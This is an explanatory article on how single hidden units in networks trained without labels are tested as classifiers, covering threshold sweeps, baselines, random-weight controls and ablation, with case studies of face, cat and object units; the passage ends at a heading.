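# Testing single hidden units in networks trained without labels

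## How one hidden unit is tested as a classifier

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output through several layers of simple arithmetic. Each number it computes between the input and the final output is the value of a hidden unit. A training algorithm adjusts the weights in this arithmetic, often millions or billions of them, until the network does well at some task, but nobody specifies what any particular hidden unit should represent. Researchers have still found single units whose values track something a person would name, such as a cat or a compliment, even in networks that were never given labels for it.

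A network can be trained on still frames from online videos with the sole task of reconstructing each frame from a coded version of it. Some frames show people, but none is labelled as containing a face. After training, an experimenter runs several thousand labelled photographs through the network and records the value of one hidden unit for each. If the value is high for nearly all the photographs with faces and low for nearly all the others, the unit works as a face detector. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment of this kind in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* and found a unit that did fairly well. Later researchers applied the test to product reviews and program code.

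A *unit*, which many papers call a "neuron", is one number that the network computes for each input. Its *activation* is the value of that number on a given input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which a unit receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below and has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The unit multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A common last step, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. Another unit in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0.

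*Training without labels* means training a network on raw data that no one has sorted into categories. The network is trained on a task whose correct answers come from the data itself, such as rebuilding the input or predicting the next symbol.

### Three places to find a unit

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its own input. Copying is trivial if every layer is large enough, so many autoencoders narrow to a middle "code" layer and then widen again, which forces the network to keep only what it needs to rebuild the input. *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings* (Saletta and Ferretti, 2021) uses a plain autoencoder, without the penalty that some designs add to keep most units inactive most of the time. It has two hidden layers on each side of the code layer. Its input was a list of 300 or 384 numbers describing a piece of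 Java code, and training reduced the squared difference between input and output. Each unit in a plain autoencoder has one activation per input, which makes it the easiest kind to test.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network stores this state in memory cells, each holding a single number. At every step, learned gates control how much of the old number the cell keeps, how much new information enters, and how much of the result passes to the rest of the network. A cell's value after the last word of a review can therefore depend on the first word. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of product reviews. To test it, they took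 the cell values at the end of each text and squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, keep a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) and revise those lists layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, also called the MLP, which works on each token separately. Like the unit in the example above, a neuron in the feed-forward part computes a weighted sum of the token's numbers and then applies ReLU or a smoother variant of it. The resulting activation scales a fixed list of numbers, which the layer adds to the token's list. The neuron has one activation per token, so an experimenter testing it for a property of a whole sentence has to choose between the average, the maximum and the value at the last token, and the score can depend on that choice.

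### The threshold sweep

The test itself is short.

1. Collect examples with and without the property, and label them.
2. Run the trained network on all of them, with its weights frozen, and record every unit's activation on every example.
3. For each unit, place evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation. Each threshold gives a rule: answer "yes" if the activation exceeds it and "no" otherwise.
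4. Count how often each rule is right. The unit's score is the accuracy of its best threshold.
5. Report the highest-scoring unit. Its score is the best-unit accuracy.

Le and colleagues tried 20 thresholds per unit, and Saletta and Ferretti tried ten. With ten images, two units and four thresholds, one can run the test by hand.

| Image | Cat? | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.45 |
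| 2 | yes | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | yes | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 5 | yes | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 6 | no | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 7 | no | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 8 | no | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 9 | no | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | no | 0.05 | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.6, unit A exceeds it on images 1 to 4 and on nothing else. It gets four cats and all five other images right and misses the cat in image 5. The full sweep looks like this:

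| Threshold | Unit A, correct of 10 | Unit B, correct of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 6 |

Unit A scores 90% and unit B scores 60%, and the reported result is unit A's 90%. Unit B's score is somewhat suspect because it is the best result from four thresholds. Its values hardly differ between cats and other images, and at two of the thresholds it does no better than chance.

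Training this network required no labels, but choosing unit A over unit B and 0.6 over the other thresholds did. In a network with thousands of units, that is a substantial use of labelled data. Someone with the same network but no labels would have a cat detector without knowing which unit it was.

### What to set beside the score

The simplest baseline is a rule that always guesses the more common answer. Le and colleagues had 13,026 faces among 37,000 test images, so always answering "no face" is right 64.8% of the time. Their best unit reached 81.7%, which is 17 points above that baseline and 32 above a coin flip. Saletta and Ferretti tested on equal numbers of both classes, so the baseline is 50% and scores are easier to compare.

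A property may also be easy to detect directly from the input. The brightness of one pixel near the top of a photograph separates day from night fairly well, so a unit that does the same shows little about what the network has learned. Raw input features should therefore go through the same threshold sweep. Le and colleagues drew 100,000 random patches from their training images, measured how closely each test image resembled each patch, and tried 20 thresholds on the similarities. The best patch detected faces with 74.0% accuracy. This baseline is demanding because it is the best result from 100,000 patches, some of which could score well by chance.

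An experimenter can also measure how much better the whole network does than its best unit by using a *probe*. This is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, that the experimenter trains on labelled data to predict a property from many activations at once. The threshold classifier is the smallest possible probe, and Feucht and Bau describe versions in between that may read only *k* units. If a probe on all units scores far higher than the best unit, much of the network's information about the property lies in a pattern across units. If the scores are close, the best unit holds nearly everything that a probe can extract. Radford and colleagues got 92.30% on film reviews from one sentiment unit and 92.88% from a probe on all 4,096. Even when the gap is this small, other units may hold copies of the same information.

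I think the riskiest comparison to skip is the one with an untrained copy of the network, which has the same layers and connections but random weights.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, showed pictures of faces and objects to randomly initialised copies of the image network AlexNet. In the layer they studied most closely, about 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to other images. Their significance cut-off was one in a thousand, with no correction for the number of units, so chance might account for a few dozen of these. The preference also held for face images that had not been used to find the units. Random wiring can evidently produce units that favour faces, so a researcher who never tests an untrained copy may credit training with a preference that comes from the architecture.

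Probes have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test on BERT, a language model, with 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies. The paper's method for calculating a p-value also works for best-unit accuracy. The p-value is one plus the number of random copies that match or beat the real network, divided by one plus the total number of copies. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099. With 20, it is about 0.048, just below the customary threshold of 0.05.

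The remaining comparison uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it for probes on text in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by learning the arbitrary pairings. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe has detected the property or exploited something incidental.

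Shuffling the labels should preserve the number of examples and the balance of classes, and sometimes other properties of the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by detecting an internal state's position in a sequence, so one control shuffled labels only among states at the same position.

A single unit with one threshold has little capacity to memorise, but the best of many units can still score above chance by luck. Running the same test on random labels measures this effect. When Saletta and Ferretti split their Java methods at random and ran the full sweep, the best units in their three autoencoders scored 52%, 53% and 54%.

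### How far luck can carry the best unit

Those few points above 50% are the *selection effect*, the inflation that comes from reporting the best of many units and thresholds. To estimate its size, suppose a unit has no relation to the property and the test set is balanced. Each answer then has a 50% chance of being correct, so over *n* items the unit's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*, or 3.5 percentage points for 200 items.

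One such unit will usually land between 46% and 54%. The best of 1,000 will land much higher. If the scores follow a normal curve, the expected best score is

0.5 + *z* × 0.5/√*n*,

where *z* is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are units. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, list 3.04 for 500 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. For 1,000 the value is about 3.24. With 200 test items, the best of 1,000 useless units should therefore score 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.035, or about 61%. With 10,000 items the standard deviation shrinks to half a point and the best score to about 52%.

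Adding useless units raises the 200-item figure slowly, to about 64% with ten thousand units and about 67% with a million. The number of test items has a large effect, so the risk is greater for rare properties, which tend to have few labelled examples.

The calculation assumes that the units are independent and that each has one threshold, fixed in advance. Real units are often correlated, so 1,000 of them amount to fewer than 1,000 separate attempts, and the true inflation is smaller. Sweeping 10 or 20 thresholds increases the inflation, because each unit gets several attempts. Rerunning the sweep on shuffled labels accounts for both effects without a formula.

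A better method is to avoid the inflation by choosing the unit and its threshold on one sample and scoring them on another. A useless unit then scores 50% on average. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls selecting and testing on the same data circular analysis, or "double dipping". A famous example from neuroscience shows the danger of searching many places without correcting for it. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis picked out spots in the fish that predicted the emotions shown.

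Le and colleagues chose their unit and scored it on the same 37,000 images. With that many images, luck could have added about one percentage point to the score at most, even with a million units to choose from, so this flaw cannot explain their result. Testing on new images removes only the effect of luck. Face-preferring units in untrained networks kept their preference on new images, so a comparison with an untrained copy of the network is still needed to show what training contributed.

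### Predicting a property, using a unit, and having no other

A unit that passes these comparisons predicts the property. The threshold classifier does not show that the network uses the unit, or that the property is represented only in that unit, because the test only involves observing the network as it runs.

Finding out whether the network uses a unit requires changing the unit's activation. *Ablation* fixes the activation at zero or at its average to see what the network can no longer do. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which removing a single "snow" unit reduced accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. *Clamping* holds the unit at a chosen value while the network generates something, to see whether the output changes. When Radford and colleagues clamped their sentiment unit, the network generated positive or negative reviews depending on the value.

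Ablation can miss a unit that the network does use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which an input *X* is 0 or 1, two units *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves the output correct, because the other still copies the input. An experimenter who ablates one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. Clamping *A* at 1 shows that it does affect the output, which is then 1 even when the input is 0.

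A large drop in performance after ablation can also mislead, because it doesn't prove that only the ablated unit carried the property. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) describes a layer of two units that both hold the same yes-or-no answer, while the next layer reads only the first. Ablating the first unit ruins the network's performance, but a new probe can easily read the answer from the second. Testing whether only one unit carries a property therefore requires removing that unit, training a new probe on the remaining units, and checking whether the probe's accuracy falls to chance.

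Jiang ran this check on small networks that tracked quantities such as the nesting depth of brackets. Jiang removed directions, which are weighted combinations of units; a single unit is the simplest case. In one transformer, removing the direction that a probe had found lowered task accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe still scored 100%. Jiang then kept removing directions and refitting. In layers 128 units wide, the probe usually fell to chance after between 66 and 100 removals, but in many cases 100 were not enough. These probes detect only weighted sums, so information encoded in other ways could remain even after the probe falls to chance.

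### Grandmother cells

The idea of one unit for one concept appeared earlier in neuroscience. Around 1969 the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. For a long time the idea was used mostly as a joke or as a contrast to the view that the brain represents things by patterns over many cells. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the human brain that responded very selectively, including one that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Feucht and Bau point out that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the researchers behind that finding, has since come to doubt this line of work. Le and colleagues had the grandmother cell in mind when they asked whether such selectivity could arise from unlabelled images.

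A code is *localised* if one unit carries a property, *sparse* if a few units carry it, and *distributed* if it takes a pattern over many units. A grandmother cell must carry the property alone and also ignore everything else. The threshold sweep tests this second requirement only against the negative examples it is given. A cat unit that also responds to teapots will still pass with a high score if those examples include no teapots.

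A network with more concepts than units cannot give each concept its own unit, so units have to help represent several concepts, which researchers call superposition. This is a reason to expect few grandmother cells, units that each represent a single concept. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked for exceptions in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They fed it emergency-department records and treated diagnostic codes as concepts. For each of 2,304 neurons, they computed how much of its association with all the concepts fell on a single one, with 1 meaning that it was associated with only that concept. The highest value was 0.73. After a correction for the number of neuron–concept pairs, the best pair was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks.

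In the task of predicting critical outcomes, a neuron in the first layer had the strongest association with transport accidents of all 2,304 neurons. Some neuron has to rank first for every concept, so ranking first is not enough to show that it specializes in that concept. This neuron was one of the failures, with a score of 0.30 on the specialist scale and a corrected p-value of 1.00.

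## Face, cat and body units in a network trained on video frames

Before 2012, algorithms that learned from unlabelled images mostly produced detectors for edges and blobs. Training was slow, so researchers used small images and small networks, and Le and colleagues suspected that this was part of why more complex features had not formed. Earlier systems had learned to detect faces without labels, but from collections of aligned face photographs that people had already separated from other images. Le and colleagues wanted to see whether a face unit would form when faces were just one of thousands of things in the training images.

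The training set contained one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, in colour and 200 pixels square. To estimate how common faces were, the researchers ran an off-the-shelf face detector on 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels. It found a face in fewer than 3% of them. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

### Reconstruction, pooling and sparsity

The network has nine layers, arranged in three stages of three. Each stage starts with a layer of filters, which compute weighted sums over a small window of the input (18 by 18 pixels in the experiments). Each unit in the next layer, the pooling layer, squares the filter outputs from a 5-by-5 neighbourhood, adds them up and takes the square root. The last layer, local contrast normalisation, subtracts a weighted average of the neighbouring values from each value, then divides the result by the typical size of those neighbouring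 values. This evens out differences between faint and bold patterns. Unlike most image networks, which reuse the same filters at every position in the image, this one learns separate weights for each position. It has a billion weights in all.

Each stage learns by rebuilding its own input, which is the frame for the first stage and the output of the stage below for the others. Training adjusts the weights to minimise this quantity, added up over the three stages:

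Σᵢ ( ‖*W*₂*W*₁ᵀ*x*⁽ⁱ⁾ − *x*⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + *H*ⱼ(*W*₁ᵀ*x*⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

*x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the *i*-th input and *W*₁ holds the filter weights, so *W*₁ᵀ*x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of filter outputs. *W*₂ reconstructs the input from that list. The first term is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the input, which is small only if the filters keep most of the information. The second term adds up the activations of all the pooling units. *H*ⱼ stays fixed during training and picks out the filters in pool *j*, whose squared outputs go under the square root. The small constant ε keeps the square root smooth near zero, and λ, set to 0.1, is the weight of the second term relative to the first.

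Because of the square root, the penalty is lower when active filters share a pool. Suppose four filters each output 1. The penalty is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 if they share a pool and 4 if they sit in four different pools. Each filter stays in its pool, but training can change what it responds to, and so tends to fill each pool with filters that are active on the same images, such as filters for one edge in slightly different positions. When the edge moves, one filter's output falls and another's rises, so the pool's value barely changes. For example, outputs of 3 and 1 give √(3² + 1²) = √10, and so do outputs of 1 and 3.

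The penalty also favours units whose activation is low on most images. A pooling unit with an activation of 2 on one image and 0 on three others adds 2 to the total. One with an activation of 1 on all four images adds 4, although the squared activations sum to 4 in both cases.

Three such stages in a row should produce units that respond rarely, strongly and to many variants of one pattern. A face unit fits that description, but the formula does not require one, and a network that spread faces over fifty units might reach just as low a value. Le and colleagues did not report a version without pooling or without the penalty, so how much either contributed is unknown. When they removed the contrast normalisation, the best face score fell by about three points.

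### Three scores and what they amount to

The faces in the face test came from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, and the other pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Le and colleagues also built a test set for cat faces, with 10,000 cats among 28,409 images, and one for human bodies, with the same numbers of positive and negative images as the face test. All three sets have the same baseline because they have the same share of negatives. Le and colleagues ran the threshold sweep on every unit.

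| Detector | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, same network with random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit, trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best unit, full network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

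The paper's text gives different figures for the last row, 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats, but the differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

Raw accuracy overstates how well these units perform because the baseline is already high. A rule that always says "no" is wrong on 35.2% of the face test images, while the face unit is wrong on 18.3%, so the unit removes about 48% of the errors. The body unit removes about 34%, and the famous cat unit about 28%. On the cat test set, always saying "no" produces 10,000 mistakes, and the cat unit still makes about 7,200. Among 100,000 raw image patches, the best one for faces removed 26% of the errors, nearly the same share as the cat unit removed on cats. The best patch for cats removed only 9%, so cats are evidently harder to detect.

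The choice of test images could have raised or lowered the scores. The faces and cats came from different collections than the pictures without them, so a unit could score higher by detecting differences in framing or photographic style. Baek and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains faces even though it has no category for them. Le and colleagues drew their ImageNet pictures at random, so the face unit may have been marked wrong for responding to faces in those pictures. The images with and without bodies both came from one set of black-and-white pictures made for pedestrian detection, so they are less likely to differ in style.

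### What the controls rule out

The copy with random weights had the same layers and as many units to search, but its best face unit scored only 67.0%. Architecture and lucky selection therefore explain about 2 of the 17 points by which the trained face unit beat the baseline. Le and colleagues reported one score per concept for this control, without the spread across many random copies, but scores would have to vary widely between copies to close a gap of nearly 15 points.

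The image patches test a different explanation, that the unit merely compares each picture with a stored template. The best patch scored 7.7 points lower than the unit for faces, 8.7 for bodies and 6.8 for cats. The first-layer units did worse than the patches, probably because each covers only a small window of the test image, while a patch covers all of it. Their low scores show that the later stages improved on the first layer.

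Other methods of learning without labels scored lower when given the same number of machines for the same three days, so large amounts of video and computing time were not enough on their own. A more conventional autoencoder reached 72.3% on faces with three layers and 70.9% with six. K-means, an algorithm that sorts images into clusters by similarity, reached 72.5% with 30,000 clusters on shrunken images.

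In the most informative control, Le and colleagues used a face detector to remove every training frame in which it found a face, then trained the network again. The best unit now scored 72.5% on the face test. This was 5.5 points better than the untrained network, so the network must have learned something from other images that helps to pick out faces. But it was 9.2 points worse than the original trained network, so most of the improvement from training depended on frames with faces in them.

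This control is imperfect because removing frames with visible faces also removed the hair, shoulders and rooms that tend to appear in them, and the detector surely missed some faces. A better version would have removed an equal number of frames without faces from another copy of the training set.

### Preferred images and ten distorted faces

Le and colleagues used two methods to find out which feature of a face activates the unit, since accuracy does not show this. They collected the 48 test images that activated it most, and they used numerical optimisation to construct an input of fixed overall strength that activated it as much as possible. The constructed image looked like a blurry face. The same optimisation procedure produced a cat's face for the cat unit and a human outline for the body unit.

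These pictures are the paper's best-known result, and it is easy to read too much into them. A unit whose top 48 images out of 37,000 all show faces can still miss thousands of other faces. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined this problem in image networks trained with labels. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images it responded to most strongly showed the same kind of object. Gale and her co-authors checked the most selective units on all images and found that the units missed many examples of their object, responded to many other things, or both.

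To test whether the face unit tolerates distortion, Le and colleagues shifted and rescaled ten face images and plotted the unit's average activation. They tested rotation in depth with ten sequences of a head turning. The average stayed fairly high over a range of changes. This is evidence that the unit does more than match faces of one size in one position, but ten faces is a small sample, and the average could stay high even if the unit failed on some of them. The researchers also did not test distorted non-faces for comparison.

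### No probe and no ablation

Le and colleagues chose the unit and its threshold using the test images, which matters little with so many images. A larger gap is that nobody trained a probe on all the units for the same face test. The published numbers therefore don't show whether the best unit held nearly all the information such a probe could extract or contributed modestly to a pattern spread over many units. They also don't show how many other units scored close to 81.7%. Without an ablation, it is also unknown whether later layers or the reconstruction depended on the face unit.

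Le and colleagues also used many units at once, but for a different task. They took a network trained without labels on YouTube and ImageNet pictures, added classifiers on top, and trained the whole network further with ImageNet's labels. It then chose the correct category out of about 22,000 for 15.8% of pictures, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier method. Starting from random weights instead gave 13.6%, so the training without labels added 2.2 percentage points. Because the labelled training changed weights throughout the network, the result doesn't show whether single units had represented the categories before.

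### Repeating the experiment with other networks

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment on three machines with graphics processors. They trained a network of nearly identical design, with 1.8 billion weights, on 10 million YouTube thumbnails. The best face unit reached 88.2% accuracy, making about a third as many errors as always answering "no", which scored 64.7%. The best unit for upper bodies reached 80.2% and the best for cats 73.0%. The best units in a random network scored 64.8%.

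They also trained a network with 11 billion weights on the same images. To their surprise, its best units were less accurate, at 86.5% for faces, 74.5% for upper bodies and 69.4% for cats. The larger network also had larger filters and little tuning, so its size may not be the cause. It may have contained less information about cats, or as much information spread over more units. Best-unit accuracy cannot distinguish these possibilities, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of what a network has learned.

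Coates, Karpathy and Ng also obtained face units, using a different method, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2012). They cut 57 million small patches at random from YouTube thumbnails. Their algorithm, a form of k-means, describes each patch with a single filter, scaled up or down, and adjusts the filters until the descriptions fit as closely as possible. Each filter comes to represent a cluster of similar patches. A second step groups similar filters and keeps the highest output in each group, and the algorithm then repeats both steps on the results. Far fewer than one patch in a thousand showed a well-framed face, so the face filters cannot have arisen because people center faces in pictures.

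Coates, Karpathy and Ng scored each filter by its precision (the share of its detections that are correct), averaged over all levels of recall (the share of faces it finds). The best filter scored 86%, compared with 77% for a linear classifier trained with labels on the raw pixels and 64% for the best filter learned from whole patches in a single step. Face detection was spread over a handful of filters, each of which did well on faces of a particular size in a particular place. A unit that pooled several of these filters responded to more varied faces but scored 80%. This looks like a sparse code on the scale from localised to distributed.

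### Face units without training

Face units can also appear without training. Baek and colleagues found some in untrained copies of AlexNet. These units responded less to faces with their parts scrambled, so they were not just detecting eyes or skin texture. A classifier trained on the responses of a single face unit detected faces better than chance, and a classifier trained on 465 face units did about as well as one trained on the whole layer.

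They attribute this to random filters in several layers, which happen to separate some kinds of image from the rest by shape. Faces are simple and look alike, so random filters can separate them easily. They tested ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found selective units for only 39. Categories whose images clustered together in the network's activations tended to have more of these units.

Two later studies found that these preferences are fragile. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet on ImageNet pictures without using the labels, an approach now usually called self-supervised learning. Their method, Barlow Twins, makes two distorted versions of each picture and trains the network so that each output number agrees across the two versions while different output numbers stay uncorrelated.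 The researchers then looked for units that responded significantly more to faces than to bodies, scenes, objects, words and scrambled images, and did the same for bodies, scenes and words.

In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of these four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained copy. The untrained copy's preferences were about half as strong by the statistic used and did not carry over to a second set of images. Janini and Cichy (2026) got the same result with a newer design, ResNet-50, in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*. In the final stage of eight self-supervised networks, about 3.6% of units preferred faces and 3.2% preferred scenes. On average, these units kept their preferences on two new image sets, unlike units from early layers or from an untrained network.

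Baek and colleagues reported that their untrained units still responded more strongly to faces when tested with new images. But they replaced only the faces, while Janini and Cichy also replaced the objects, bodies and scenes used for comparison. A unit that responds to roundish, light shapes on a plain background could pass Baek and colleagues' easier test but fail Janini and Cichy's. This seems the most likely explanation for the disagreement, though nobody has tested it on the same networks.

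Significance tests are also more lenient than the threshold sweep. With hundreds of images, a unit's average response can be reliably higher for faces than for other images even if the two sets of activations overlap so much that no threshold separates them. A figure like 35.7% is therefore the share of units with a preference, and most of those units may be poor detectors.

### Whether the images must contain faces

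Le and colleagues found that the best unit lost most of its advantage when faces were removed from the training frames. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet with labels to classify pictures from three versions of ImageNet. Compared with the untrained network, face units became more selective when the pictures included a labelled face category. They became less selective when the pictures had few faces, and also on ordinary ImageNet, where faces appear without a label of their own. Encoding a person's face does little to help a network name the fish that person is holding, but a network trained to reconstruct the frame has to encode the face along with everything else. This may be why video frames were enough to produce a face unit.

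*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) seems to conflict with the earlier result from video frames. It describes networks trained to predict the responses of human brain regions that prefer faces, words or other categories. Most of these networks still preferred their region's category after the experimenters removed it from the training images. But the brain responses came from regions with that preference, which may have shaped the filters even without images of the category. A network trained only on images has no brain responses to learn from, so the earlier result still stands.

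The face units also respond more broadly and less consistently than their name suggests. Janini and Cichy showed their networks 40 kinds of image. On average, face units responded more to animal faces than to objects, and more to objects that look like faces than to other objects. They responded more to cartoon faces than to objects in only one of the eight networks, and less in four. Janini and Cichy also shrank the pictures to a third of their width on a grey background, a stricter test of tolerance than ten rescaled faces. The units still responded more to faces, but in only four networks did the difference between faces and objects affect responses more than the difference in size.

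### Removing whole groups of units

Prince and colleagues ablated groups of units, a test that was missing in 2012. They froze their self-supervised network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The correct category was among the classifier's top five predictions 61.5% of the time. They then set every face-selective unit in the network to zero and measured the accuracy for each category again.

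ImageNet has no face category. Removing the face units reduced accuracy most on several dog breeds and on things that people tend to appear next to, such as seat belts and cradles. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by 53.2 percentage points on average. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy on those ten categories by 2.4 points. To avoid circularity, Prince and colleagues picked the ten categories using half of the images and measured the losses on the other half. Removing random groups of the same size did not produce this pattern of losses.

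The more strongly a category activated the face units before they were removed, the more accuracy it tended to lose, with a correlation of −0.61. Removing only the most selective 1% of face units in each layer gave nearly the same correlation, −0.54, so a small share of the face units accounts for much of the pattern. A penalty during the classifier's training pushed 85% of its weights to almost zero and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

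These results favour a sparse code over both a single face unit and a pattern spread evenly across the layer. They do not show that the remaining units lacked the information, because Prince and colleagues did not retrain the classifier after each removal. Jiang's experiments with refitted probes show that retraining can make a large difference, so a new classifier trained on the remaining units might have recognised many of the dogs that the original one missed.

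## Object units in image generators

In the network that Le and colleagues tested for faces and cats, each unit had one activation per picture. Most later image networks are convolutional, so each unit is a filter that the network applies at every position, and its output is a grid of activations called an activation map. If a unit responds to trees, its map should be high where the trees are and low elsewhere. Checking this is a stricter test than checking only whether the unit responds to pictures that contain trees.

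### Comparing a unit's map with an outline

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used pictures in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts. A unit's map is much coarser than the picture, so the researchers enlarged it to the same size and filled in the missing values by interpolation. A threshold then picks out the region where the unit is active. The score compares this region with the marked one and is called *intersection over union*:

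IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Both numbers are totals over all the test pictures. An IoU of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. Here is an enlarged map of 4 by 4 pixels, with the tree pixels in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | **0.8** | **0.7** | 0.2 |
| Row 3 | 0.6 | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.1 |
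| Row 4 | 0.2 | **0.4** | **0.3** | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the unit is active on five pixels, and four of them show the tree. The tree covers six pixels, so the two regions together cover 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 pixels, and the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57. Accuracy would be 13 out of 16, but answering "no tree" everywhere gets 10 out of 16. For an object that fills 2% of the pixels, answering "no object" everywhere is 98% accurate but has an IoU of 0.

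Bau and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that the unit was active on 0.5% of all positions, and counted it as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeded 0.04. This cutoff looks low partly because the threshold limits the IoU a unit can reach on large objects. If an object fills 5% of all pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of them can score at most 0.10, even if it never fires outside the object. To pass, it needs about 42% of its active area on the object, compared with 5% by chance. The cutoff is much more lenient for small objects. If an object fills 0.5% of the pixels, a unit passes with only 8% of its active area on the object.

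A unit with a low IoU can still classify whole images fairly accurately. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an airplane unit with an IoU of 0.09 in a network trained to name scenes. Using a single threshold on this unit, they distinguished airplanes from other objects in new photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

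### Tables, sofas and windows

Unlike that network, which learned from scene labels, a generative adversarial network (GAN) can be trained without labels. It consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. The two are trained against each other until the generated pictures look realistic.

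In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined generators each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. The photographs were sorted by scene, but the generators were trained without labels for objects such as doors or trees.

A generator computes its units before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" is tested by whether its activation predicts where later layers will draw a tree, not by whether it detects one. Those layers compute the whole picture from the layer under study, so that layer must contain the information about every visible object, but it remains an open question whether single units carry that information.

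For each pair of unit and concept, the researchers used separate pictures to choose the threshold that made the unit's on-off pattern most informative about the outline. One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. One unit in the living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In the table unit's layer, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in the sofa unit's layer, 65 of 512 matched sofas.

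In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues counted matches in a generator trained on 2.21 million kitchen photographs. With a cutoff of 0.04, the fifth layer had the most matches, with 19 units for objects, 41 for parts of objects, six for colours and one for a material. In the living-room generator, the first layer had almost no object units, the middle layers had many, and units in the last layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

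An untrained generator draws no objects, so the usual comparison with an untrained copy is impossible. The closest substitute is to track a generator's units during training. In a generator of bedroom images, the number of units matching objects rose during training, although part of the rise may reflect objects in the images becoming recognisable.

Bau and colleagues also used the kitchen generator's best window unit as a classifier, by applying a threshold to its peak activation. On 800 generated pictures in which windows filled more than 5% of the area and 800 in which they did not, this predicted a large window with 78.2% accuracy. The generator often drew large windows while this unit stayed inactive, so other units must be able to produce them too.

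### Outlines from a network trained with labels

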